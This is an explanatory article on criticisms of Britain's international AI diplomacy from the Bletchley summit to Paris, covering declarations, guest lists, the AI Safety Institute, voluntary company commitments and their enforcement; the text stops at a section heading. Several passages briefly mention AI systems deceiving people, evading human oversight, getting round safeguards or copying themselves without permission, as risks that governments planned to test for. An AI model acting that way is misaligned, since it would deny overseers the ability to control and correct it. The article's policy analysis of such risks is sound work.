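# Criticisms of UK international AI diplomacy from Bletchley to Paris

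## What Britain organised, signed and declined, 2023 to 2025

Governments held three international summits on artificial intelligence between November 2023 and February 2025. The United Kingdom hosted the first, at Bletchley Park in Milton Keynes, and co-hosted the second with South Korea. It attended the third, in Paris, but did not sign the leaders' statement, which about 60 other governments and international bodies endorsed. Campaigners, researchers and others have criticised this diplomacy on several grounds, and much of the disagreement depends on what the summit documents contain and who endorsed them.

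Frontier AI, the official subject of the Bletchley summit, means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Critics who think the summits dwelt too much on that possibility usually contrast it with present harms, the damage AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, intrusive surveillance and unfair dismissal by algorithm. Civil society means organisations outside government and business, such as trade unions, rights groups, charities and campaigns. The Global South is shorthand for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The label is loose, since it includes China by income even though China is one of the leading powers in AI.

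### Before Bletchley

The idea of a British AI summit predates ChatGPT. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of UK AI policy, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace it to a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which wanted Britain to convene a global summit on the ethical use of AI in London by the end of 2019. The committee had considered superintelligent machines but judged the real risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature": biased algorithms, data protection and the market power of a few technology companies. Ministers mostly worked from the same assumptions for the next four years. As late as July 2022, a government policy paper asked regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones.

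OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, which, according to Ritchie and colleagues, strengthened fears that this light-touch approach would not be enough. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, set up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023 and announced in June that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. DSIT, under the technology secretary Michelle Donelan, did most of the organising, but Downing Street stayed closely involved. Sunak appointed two personal representatives, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, to open talks with other governments and with the companies building the largest models.

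### The Bletchley summit and its Declaration

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 in the country house where Alan Turing and other codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. About 150 people came, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), among them ministers, company executives, academics and civil society leaders. The official introduction, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), gave the meeting five objectives:

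1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action;
2. a process for continuing international collaboration on frontier AI safety, including support for national and international frameworks;
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
4. areas for joint safety research, including ways to evaluate what models can do and new standards;
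5. a showcase of how safe development would let AI do good around the world.

Four of the five concern safety at the frontier. The same guidance defined frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one by 2026. It also named two kinds of risk for the summit to concentrate on: misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over systems whose behaviour departs from what people intend. For misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, the government pointed to work already under way at home and in bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

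On the first day, the countries present agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The short text, available in full in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), begins with AI in housing, employment, education, health and justice. The governments affirm that fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and human oversight all need attention. They then turn to the most capable models, naming cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation as areas of special concern. They accept that these models have the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. The text does not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

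The Declaration creates no legal duties, sets no targets, and has no reporting requirement or body to check on progress. The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, to develop "risk-based policies" in their own countries, to support an international network of safety research, and to meet again in 2024. They added that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances and law, which leaves each government free to decide what policy is suitable. They also declared that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

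Counts of the countries that endorsed the Declaration vary, mainly because of the European Union. The official list has 29 entries, made up of 28 countries and the EU. On the day, the UK government (2023) announced 28 countries in a press release, and a week later DSIT's statement to the House of Lords, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), referred to "28 governments". Ritchie and colleagues put attendance at 27 countries, perhaps because they leave out the host. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, so the current total is 29 countries and the EU. The usual verb, "signed", slightly overstates what the countries did, since the document only lists them as "represented" at the summit.

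China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration. Ritchie and colleagues consider it distinctive because the two countries had never before signed the same major international declaration on AI safety. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also signed. The African signatories were Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

On the second day, a smaller group went further and backed a plan for governments to take part in testing new models, including pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its developer releases it. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the group's members, who included the leaders of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US) and of the EU, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China is not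 on the list. The companies agreed to support "appropriate" independent evaluation of their next models, and the British government welcomed promises from those present to let its new institute carry out some of these evaluations.

### The institute and the scientific report

Sunak's government launched that institute, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), during the summit. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, for Civil Service World, that AISI took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while DSIT kept the job of finding new uses for AI in public services.

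*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for AISI, set its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and share information between governments, companies, academics and the public on a voluntary basis. The plans for its first evaluations were broader than the summit's agenda. They covered the help a model might give criminals or weapon-makers, the strength of its safeguards, and its ability to deceive or escape human overseers, as well as effects on society such as biased outputs, privacy harms and manipulation.

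AISI is not a regulator. Ministers wrote that it would not certify any system as "safe" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions", so a company that received a worrying result from AISI could still decide for itself whether to release the model. Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the initials.

The other lasting product of Bletchley was a scientific report. The countries at the summit agreed to support a review of what researchers knew about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and DSIT commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, to chair it. The terms are in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Bengio's team of academics would summarise existing research and produce none of their own. They would make no recommendations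 on policy or regulation. A panel with members from the participating countries would advise them, and Britain would supply the secretariat, which it placed inside AISI. China, though absent from the testing plan, is among the countries listed here. (So is Mexico, which does not appear under the Declaration.)

Bengio's group published an interim version in time for the Seoul summit. It published the first full edition, by then renamed the International AI Safety Report, on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit.

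### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit was planned as a smaller event. DSIT had told Parliament in November 2023 to expect a "mini virtual Summit" within six months, followed by a full summit in France. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, chaired the leaders' session by video link, and ministers met in person the next day, as China Daily reported.

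The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three texts that came out of the summit. The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration and an attached statement of intent on safety science. The same ten countries had joined the testing plan at Bletchley. The third text, a ministers' statement, was backed by 27 countries and the EU. Compared with the Bletchley list, Mexico and New Zealand are new, and Brazil, China and Ireland are missing. China, whose presence had been the most striking thing about Bletchley, therefore endorsed none of the three texts.

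The Seoul summit had a broader agenda than Bletchley. Leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as goals that belong together, and ministers wrote about energy use, skills, small companies and the participation of developing countries. The ministers were also more specific about safety than anyone had been at Bletchley. They said a model's risks could be severe if it could meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, whether by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to define the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without countermeasures, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit.

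The leaders' statement of intent concerned the new safety institutes. Several governments had followed Britain in founding one. The UK government described an agreement to link the institutes, including those of the US, Japan and Singapore, in a network that would share information about models and monitor safety incidents. AI companies also made voluntary pledges at Seoul, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

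### A new government, and Paris

Sunak lost the July 2024 general election, and Labour's Keir Starmer replaced him. DSIT remained the lead department, with Peter Kyle as the new technology secretary. In January 2025, Kyle still claimed that Britain led on AI safety, in his introduction to a plan mostly about AI's economic opportunities.

France held the third summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with President Emmanuel Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as joint chairs. The French called it the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title, and invited participants from more than 100 countries. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo written shortly before the event, described how the summits' scope had grown. Bletchley dealt with the safety of advanced AI, Seoul added its benefits, and the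 Paris programme included subjects not specific to advanced AI, such as the future of work, innovation and culture. The memo, which Bengio co-wrote with many others, recommended that later summits keep the governance of advanced AI at their core and give the wider questions a separate track.

The Paris statement reflects the French programme. In the text that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, the signatories set six priorities:

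- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- innovation without market concentration;
- good effects on jobs and labour markets;
- sustainability "for people and the planet";
- closer international cooperation on governance.

Founding members launched a platform and incubator for "public interest" AI to support shared data, open tools and technical help for countries with less capacity. The signatories welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They also reaffirmed plans for a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

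Only one short paragraph of the statement is mainly about safety. In it the signatories commend Bletchley and Seoul and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The statement does not use the words "frontier" or "catastrophic", both prominent at Bletchley, or include Seoul's thresholds for severe risk. Like the Bletchley Declaration, it imposes no legal duties. It also leaves out military uses of AI. The version in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) opens with a note limiting it to civil applications, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

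The Canadian copy lists 60 signatories: 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, a news report on the closing day, gives the number as 61 countries. The counts may differ because of timing, since the French presidency said more countries could still join (Business Recorder, *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025). China, India, Japan, Australia, Canada and South Korea signed. Seven African states also signed, up from three at Bletchley.

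The United Kingdom and the United States did not sign the Paris statement. Starmer's spokesperson told reporters that the government would only ever join initiatives in the national interest, and a brief official statement cited gaps on global governance and national security. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the Canadian list of signatories, though their absence attracted far less attention. The other 22 of the 28 Bletchley countries signed.

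### Who is responsible now

Responsibility for this policy has since moved again. Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, and that day Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026) reported that he would probably abolish DSIT, Sunak's department. Burnham did abolish it. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, AI strategy and AISI go to the Cabinet Office, with a new AI taskforce at the centre of government. DSIT's other work went to the business and culture departments. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, Dunlop called the break-up a mistake, arguing that DSIT had been able to consider AI alongside the rest of digital policy. Burnham has taken up summit diplomacy himself. The Prime Minister's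 Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records his proposal on 30 November for an international agreement on human control of AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

Critics of UK AI diplomacy from Bletchley to Paris mainly argue that Britain put speculative risks before present harms, gave civil society and the Global South too little room, obtained only voluntary promises, and later turned toward the United States and national security.

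## The objection to the summits' agenda and guest lists

More than 100 organisations and individuals made the complaint about speculative risks in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October 2023, before the Bletchley summit opened. The letter called the summit "a missed opportunity". The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed, as did union federations from the United States and Europe. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also names as signatories Tabitha Goldstaub, former chair of the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had been interim chair of the advisory board of the government's data ethics centre.

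The signatories thought the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. They listed harms that were already happening: workers fired by algorithm, borrowers unfairly profiled by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and artists and small firms squeezed out by a few large companies. They also complained that the corporations building frontier systems "now seek to shape the rules". They argued that dealing with today's harms first would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and did not deny that those risks exist.

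On the guest list, they described a "closed door event" in which civil society's involvement was "selective and limited". They wanted the communities most exposed to AI harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table". An equal seat would mean much more than an invitation, because it would include a share in setting the agenda. In the Connected by Data press release *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, Cantwell-Corn called for a rethink of AI policymaking well beyond the summit.

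Damini Satija, who headed Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab, made the charge more concrete. She noted that Sunak had just promoted AI as a way to "clamp down on benefit fraudsters". She replied that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had unfairly subjected disabled people to fraud investigations in an earlier experiment with such technology, and that the Dutch tax authorities had used a discriminatory system to look for false child-benefit claims. Her argument is harder to dismiss than a general appeal to present harms because the British government itself used the system in the first case.

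The scholarly article *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) finds fault with both sides. It accepts that existential risk deserves some attention but questions ranking it above everything else, which it describes as a habit of wealthy parties in the Global North, "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It also finds the usual list of immediate harms inadequate for the Global South, and points to the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered even before large language models. By that standard, the open letter's examples, mostly from workplaces, lending and policing, are also incomplete.

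### Why the government chose frontier risks

In its published introduction to the summit, the UK government defined AI safety broadly, as preventing physical, psychological, economic and other harms at any scale from one individual to the whole world, which would include an unfair dismissal by algorithm. It deliberately limited the summit to misuse and loss of control because it thought these risks were the most likely to arise at the frontier and urgently needed an international conversation. It wrote that problems such as bias and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes", and that it left them out to avoid duplicating work, not to minimise them.

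Sunak gave a simpler reason in a speech on 26 October. Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that existential risk was not something people needed "to be losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it did come about.

This division of work is a fair defence if the other forums do their part. At home, the government pointed to its white paper on AI regulation, while Sunak said in the same speech that Britain would not rush to regulate. Abroad, it relied on bodies such as the OECD, the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental forum. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, lists nine countries at Bletchley that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or GPAI, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. So the government was leaving bias and job loss to forums where most of the African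 governments it had just invited were not members.

The programme was less one-sided than the letter suggests. The UK government had published it on 16 October, with eight roundtables for the first day, four on risks and four on how to respond. Only one of the risk roundtables was specifically about loss of control. Another dealt with AI's integration into society, including election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality, and the other two covered misuse and unpredictable leaps in capability.

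The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects summaries of the groups' conclusions, agreed with the chairs. The loss-of-control group, under the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, concluded that "current models do not present an existential risk" and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build systems that would substantially evade human control. It also thought there was too little evidence to rule out a future existential threat, and suggested that greater restrictions, or even a pause in some frontier development, might be suitable. The group was reassured partly because models needed human prompting and generally failed at planning over time, which was true of models in 2023 but not of those in 2026. The misuse group judged that the best models of the day already made cyberattacks and weapons design "slightly easier" for unskilled attackers, a present but modest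 risk.

The societal group, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Institute, borrowed the language of existential risk, describing the risks of known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy and liability apply to AI, and to bring a wide range of citizens onto advisory boards. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, also used the term in a speech in London that day. According to CSIS, she asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly patient to lose a healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm.

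The UK government's closing summary recorded that participants wanted current harms tackled with "the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks, and that the two efforts were "not mutually exclusive". It described misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". The main follow-up work (a testing plan, a scientific report and AISI) also concerned frontier models. AISI's first plans included bias, but a later government dropped it from the institute's focus. The critics therefore have a stronger case against the follow-up work, none of which was mainly about employment, credit or policing, than against the discussions at Bletchley.

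### Who attended

The official participant lists allow a rough check of the charge of exclusion, though they show only which organisations took part, not how many people attended or who spoke for how long. Both lists come from the UK government, the Seoul one from its *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

| Type of participant | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic and civil society bodies | 46 | 9 |
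| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 |
| Governments, including hosts | 28 | 20 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 3 |
| Trade unions | 0 | 0 |

More than half of the 46 organisations counted for Bletchley are universities, academies or research institutes, so the first figure is less generous than it looks. Several others, such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, are best known for work on extreme risks. Critics of AI's present harms did attend, including the Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute and even two backers of the open letter, AI Now and the Mozilla Foundation. The letter's phrase "selective and limited" is therefore more accurate than "excluded", which some of its supporters used.

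No trade union appears on either list, although AI's effect on work was one of the most widely shared worries of the period. Amnesty, Liberty, Privacy International and the letter's three coordinators were also missing. CSIS reports that most of the civil society organisations in London for the week met separately at the British Library.

One participating government shared the complaint. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, said after the first day that she wanted trade unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits, along with more voices from the Global South, Computer Weekly reported. Instead, industry's share of the guest list grew at Seoul. The organisers had planned a smaller event, but they cut academic and civil society bodies by about four-fifths and industry bodies by only a little over half, leaving two companies for every academic or civil society body.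 AI Now and Mozilla were no longer on the list. South Korea co-hosted the summit, so Britain was not solely responsible for these changes.

The UK government argued that a useful conversation had to be small and that it had heard from the wider public beforehand. It had planned for about 100 participants. In its account of the preparations, it reported 24 events, most of them with a minister present, and said it had engaged hundreds of people and organisations. It named as partners the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, the Founders Forum and techUK, a trade association for technology companies. Participants at these events raised deepfakes, job losses and discrimination, and broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the agenda. Donelan also held a roundtable with civil society groups.

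This was real consultation, but it came late. The government had fixed the summit's five objectives by 4 September and published the programme on 16 October. Two of the four official partner events, at techUK and the Royal Society, took place after that. What people said there could inform the discussions at Bletchley but could hardly have changed their topics. None of the named partners was a union or a human rights organisation.

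### The Global South

Bletchley included a wider range of governments than most AI diplomacy of its time. A week after the summit, the UK government told Parliament that the countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which included India, Brazil and three African states, represented a majority of the world's population.

On the second day, however, no African or Latin American government took part in the session that produced the testing plan, and neither did India. Donelan met other ministers during that session.

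The UK government presented the session as a meeting of governments with "actors developing AI within their countries". That explains the choice only in part. The ten companies there all came from the United States, Britain or France, so seven of the ten countries had no company of their own in the room. Japan and Italy were closer allies than Kenya or Brazil, but on the evidence of that list they had no more of the firms whose models were to be tested. For everyone else there was a promise to "look to support" testing capacity in developing countries. At Seoul, Rwanda was the only African government on the participant list, and Latin America had none. (Kenya and Nigeria endorsed the ministers' statement there without appearing on the list.)

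This was part of a wider pattern. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, belonged to none of them, while seven belonged to all. Slides published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, identify the seven as the G7 members, including Britain. The slides explain that a country counted only if it had co-signed the relevant documents itself, so including countries represented through the EU or the African Union would reduce the figure of 118. Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* argues that there is nothing sinister in the pattern, because AI is most advanced in the G7 and small groups of like-minded countries move faster. Speed is a good reason to start with a small group, but it is less helpful in deciding when to admit other countries, or on what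 terms.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a paper by African researchers, argues that global safety debates have not meaningfully integrated African perspectives, and that a growing focus on technical questions may cause socio-economic effects to be overlooked. Its examples include AI-altered audio in Kenya's 2022 election, police use of facial recognition in Uganda, and models trained mostly on European and American data. The paper reports concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured, and no dedicated AI safety institute on the continent.

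Segun and colleagues are not hostile to the Bletchley agenda, though. They credit the summit with making AI safety a matter of global policy, organise their own list of risks around the International AI Safety Report, and ask for an African institute on similar lines. Their list includes loss of control and military AI as well as bias and jobs. Their complaint differs from the open letter's, and more invitations and more money could partly address it.

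The government did offer money on the first day of Bletchley, when it announced AI for Development, an £80 million collaboration with Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation, starting in Africa. The UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) put the British share at £38 million. The programme's targets included at least eight AI research labs at African universities, sound regulation in at least ten countries, and at least five African countries with global influence over AI. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, welcomed the chance for Africans to become "producers, not just consumers".

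Part of this expanded older work. According to its website, AI4D, the programme consolidates and enlarges existing schemes, including one that Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) launched with a Swedish agency in 2020. IDRC's *Combining forces* puts the Canadian contribution at CAD 11.2 million.

*AI for Development* (2025), an annual review by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), reports that the British commitment had grown to £53 million by April 2025, of which about £6.5 million had been paid out. The programme had 12 labs in 11 African countries. IDRC alone funded two of them, but the programme had passed its target even without those two. Grant holders had helped to draft AI strategies for Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda and the African Union. The FCDO scored the programme A+, but it was assessing its own work, and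 the programme had spent its first year mostly on setting things up. Its innovations had reached 1,100 people. The review covers only the British and Canadian partnership and does not account for the whole £80 million. It refers to the involvement of USAID, the American aid agency, in the past tense.

Funding prospects have since worsened. *UK aid spending to 2029*, by Britain's independent aid watchdog, ICAI, calculates that total UK aid will fall by 42 per cent between 2023 and 2027-28, and DevelopmentAid's *Britain to continue to slash ODA spend through 2029* reports a planned cut of 56 per cent in bilateral aid to Africa by 2028/29. AI for Development is due to run until March 2029. Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, notes that digital development is not among the spending priorities the FCDO published in July 2026. He found only one digital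 line in the FCDO's published allocations, worth £70 million over three years, and could not establish whether AI for Development must be funded from it.

Even at full funding, the programme addresses only part of the objection. It pays for expertise, which can bring influence. Four of the African critics, for example, work at a Ghanaian university that hosts one of the programme's labs. But a research grant does not give a government a place in the group that tests frontier models.

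### Does talk of extreme risk crowd out present harms?

Much of the dispute is about whether talk of existential risk distracts from other AI risks. *Nature*'s editors wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for discussion of actual risks instead, in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a scholarly reply. A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out catastrophe. In the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, Britain's four national academies called for systems to deal with both immediate effects and existential concerns.

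Researchers can test whether people can hold both concerns at once. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They assigned people to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later rounds, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

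The existential headlines raised the perceived capability of AI to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower the perceived capability of AI to cause immediate harm, which also rose by 0.18 points in the first study. Across all groups in the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

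In the second study, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. Still, only the second study had British participants, so the evidence on British opinion is more limited than the total of 10,800 participants suggests.

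The experiments also don't address the critics' main concern. Survey respondents can rate one risk higher without rating another lower, but a summit has a fixed number of sessions and seats, and a government has a limited number of officials and days in Parliament. Ministers could worry equally about bias and extinction and still devote nearly all of their summit to one of them.

Britain's own record offers some evidence that attention to frontier AI displaced work on present harms, but it is not conclusive. Computer Weekly noted that the government had quietly disbanded the advisory board of its data ethics centre in September 2023, the same year it put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier AI. But ministers had preferred a light touch on everyday AI harms for years before Downing Street began to discuss extinction risk, so it is not clear that the summit prevented protections that would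 otherwise have been introduced. Settling the question would require comparing budgets, staff and legislation on present harms before and after 2023.

There is also a tactical argument for starting with present harms, even for someone whose main fear is catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues reviewed research on public opinion and tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, while concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, an agenda closer to the open letter's might have won Sunak more public support for controls on frontier AI.

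## The objection that nothing binding was agreed

People who agreed on little else in AI policy made this complaint. Some thought talk of extinction distracted from real injustices, and others thought extinction was the main problem, but neither group trusted companies to keep unenforceable promises.

In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), published on the day of Sunak's pre-summit speech, several academics wanted enforceable rules. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that governments should decide in advance how companies may design and use AI, instead of reacting to harm. He cited the European data protection directive of 1995, which had rules on automated decisions long before modern AI, and discrimination law, which applies whatever technology a firm uses. The philosopher Carissa Véliz drew on the history of car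 safety to argue that no industry can regulate itself. Matthias Holweg, of Oxford's business school, wanted companies to show before launch that systems deciding on access to finance or education meet set standards. But he doubted that British rules would matter much, because he expected firms to follow one global standard, probably the EU's AI Act.

Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, objected to voluntary commitments on the grounds of extinction risk. In *Taking control*, a paper he addressed to the Bletchley summit in October 2023 (the current text has a later date), Miotti (2025) called them "inappropriate and insufficient". He criticised the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to take precautions if it finds them. His main objection was that development continues under such a policy until someone shows that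 a model is dangerous, whereas in other high-risk industries the company must first show that its plans are safe. The company also decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, and could drop its own policy if it thought a rival was behaving worse. He added that nobody had a complete list of dangerous abilities to test for, or a proven safeguard to apply if a test found one.

Miotti wanted governments to ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations, roughly the scale of ChatGPT, except inside a single international laboratory. That would have halted commercial work on the most advanced models, and no government at Bletchley was likely to accept it. But his argument about the burden of proof doesn't depend on the ban, and a committee of MPs made a similar argument three years later.

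### Sunak's case for waiting

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October, Sunak (2023) agreed that governments should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". He proposed that government build its own expertise and test the models itself. He gave two reasons for not rushing to regulate. He held a general presumption in favour of innovation, and he asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand".

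Mittelstadt replied that this ignored years of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. He was right about biased lending or unlawful use of personal data, where existing law already defines which outcomes are unacceptable. Sunak had a better case on unreleased frontier models, since even their developers could not be sure what the models would be able to do. That uncertainty is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to hand over models for testing, because lawmakers do not need to predict what the tests will find.

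Voluntary steps did let the UK move quickly. Sunak had a testing plan a week after his speech, while the EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025. Sunak's government still accepted, in February 2024, that every country would eventually need to legislate, once governments understood the risks better.

### The testing plan and the Seoul commitments

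The UK government's record of the testing session on 2 November 2023 consists of acknowledgements, plans and a "shared ambition". Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", before and after release. The tests were to cover national security, public safety and harm to society. Governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances" and, when it was safe, to share results with other countries where companies would deploy the model. Britain's most specific undertaking was to have AISI's tests ready for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024.

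The companies accepted shared responsibility for safety, but the document sets no deadline for companies to hand over models and no penalty for refusing. It also gives the leading role to the country where the developer is based, which for most of the companies present was the United States.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 were more specific. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *16 AI Companies Sign Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the 16 initial signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. China's government endorsed none of the Seoul texts, so Zhipu's signature was the closest China came to participating. The UK government published the commitments as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024),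 and by February 2025 more organisations had signed, bringing the total to 20.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes three outcomes that companies are expected to achieve: managing the risks of their models, being accountable for doing so, and being open about how they do it. The companies' main practical promise was to publish a safety framework before the French summit, with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* highlighted another pledge, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not mitigate its risks.

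This last promise partly answers Miotti's objections, because it commits a company to stopping. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and the commitments create no inspector or penalty. They also let companies withhold sensitive commercial information from the public, though they ask companies to share the details with trusted bodies such as their "respective home governments".

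### Whether companies kept their word

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. All twelve were among the 20 signatories, and METR's count was still twelve that December. Most of the best-known American developers had complied, but Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among the signatories missing from the count.

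Twelve out of 20 is a poor rate for a pledge that only required companies to publish a document. Still, several of the twelve had published no safety framework before Seoul, and many of the frameworks appeared in the weeks around the deadline, so the pledge probably changed companies' behaviour. It also gave legislators a starting point. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines for breaches, but Britain, which had brokered the original pledge, passed no equivalent.

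A dispute over Google shows how hard the vaguer promises are to enforce. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul pledge. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. Google answered that it was fulfilling its commitments, and that AISI and other outside testers had examined the model. Both sides could defend their reading because the commitments call for openness about testing and the role of outside evaluators but set no deadline, and no one has the job of deciding who is right.

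### Labour's promised bill

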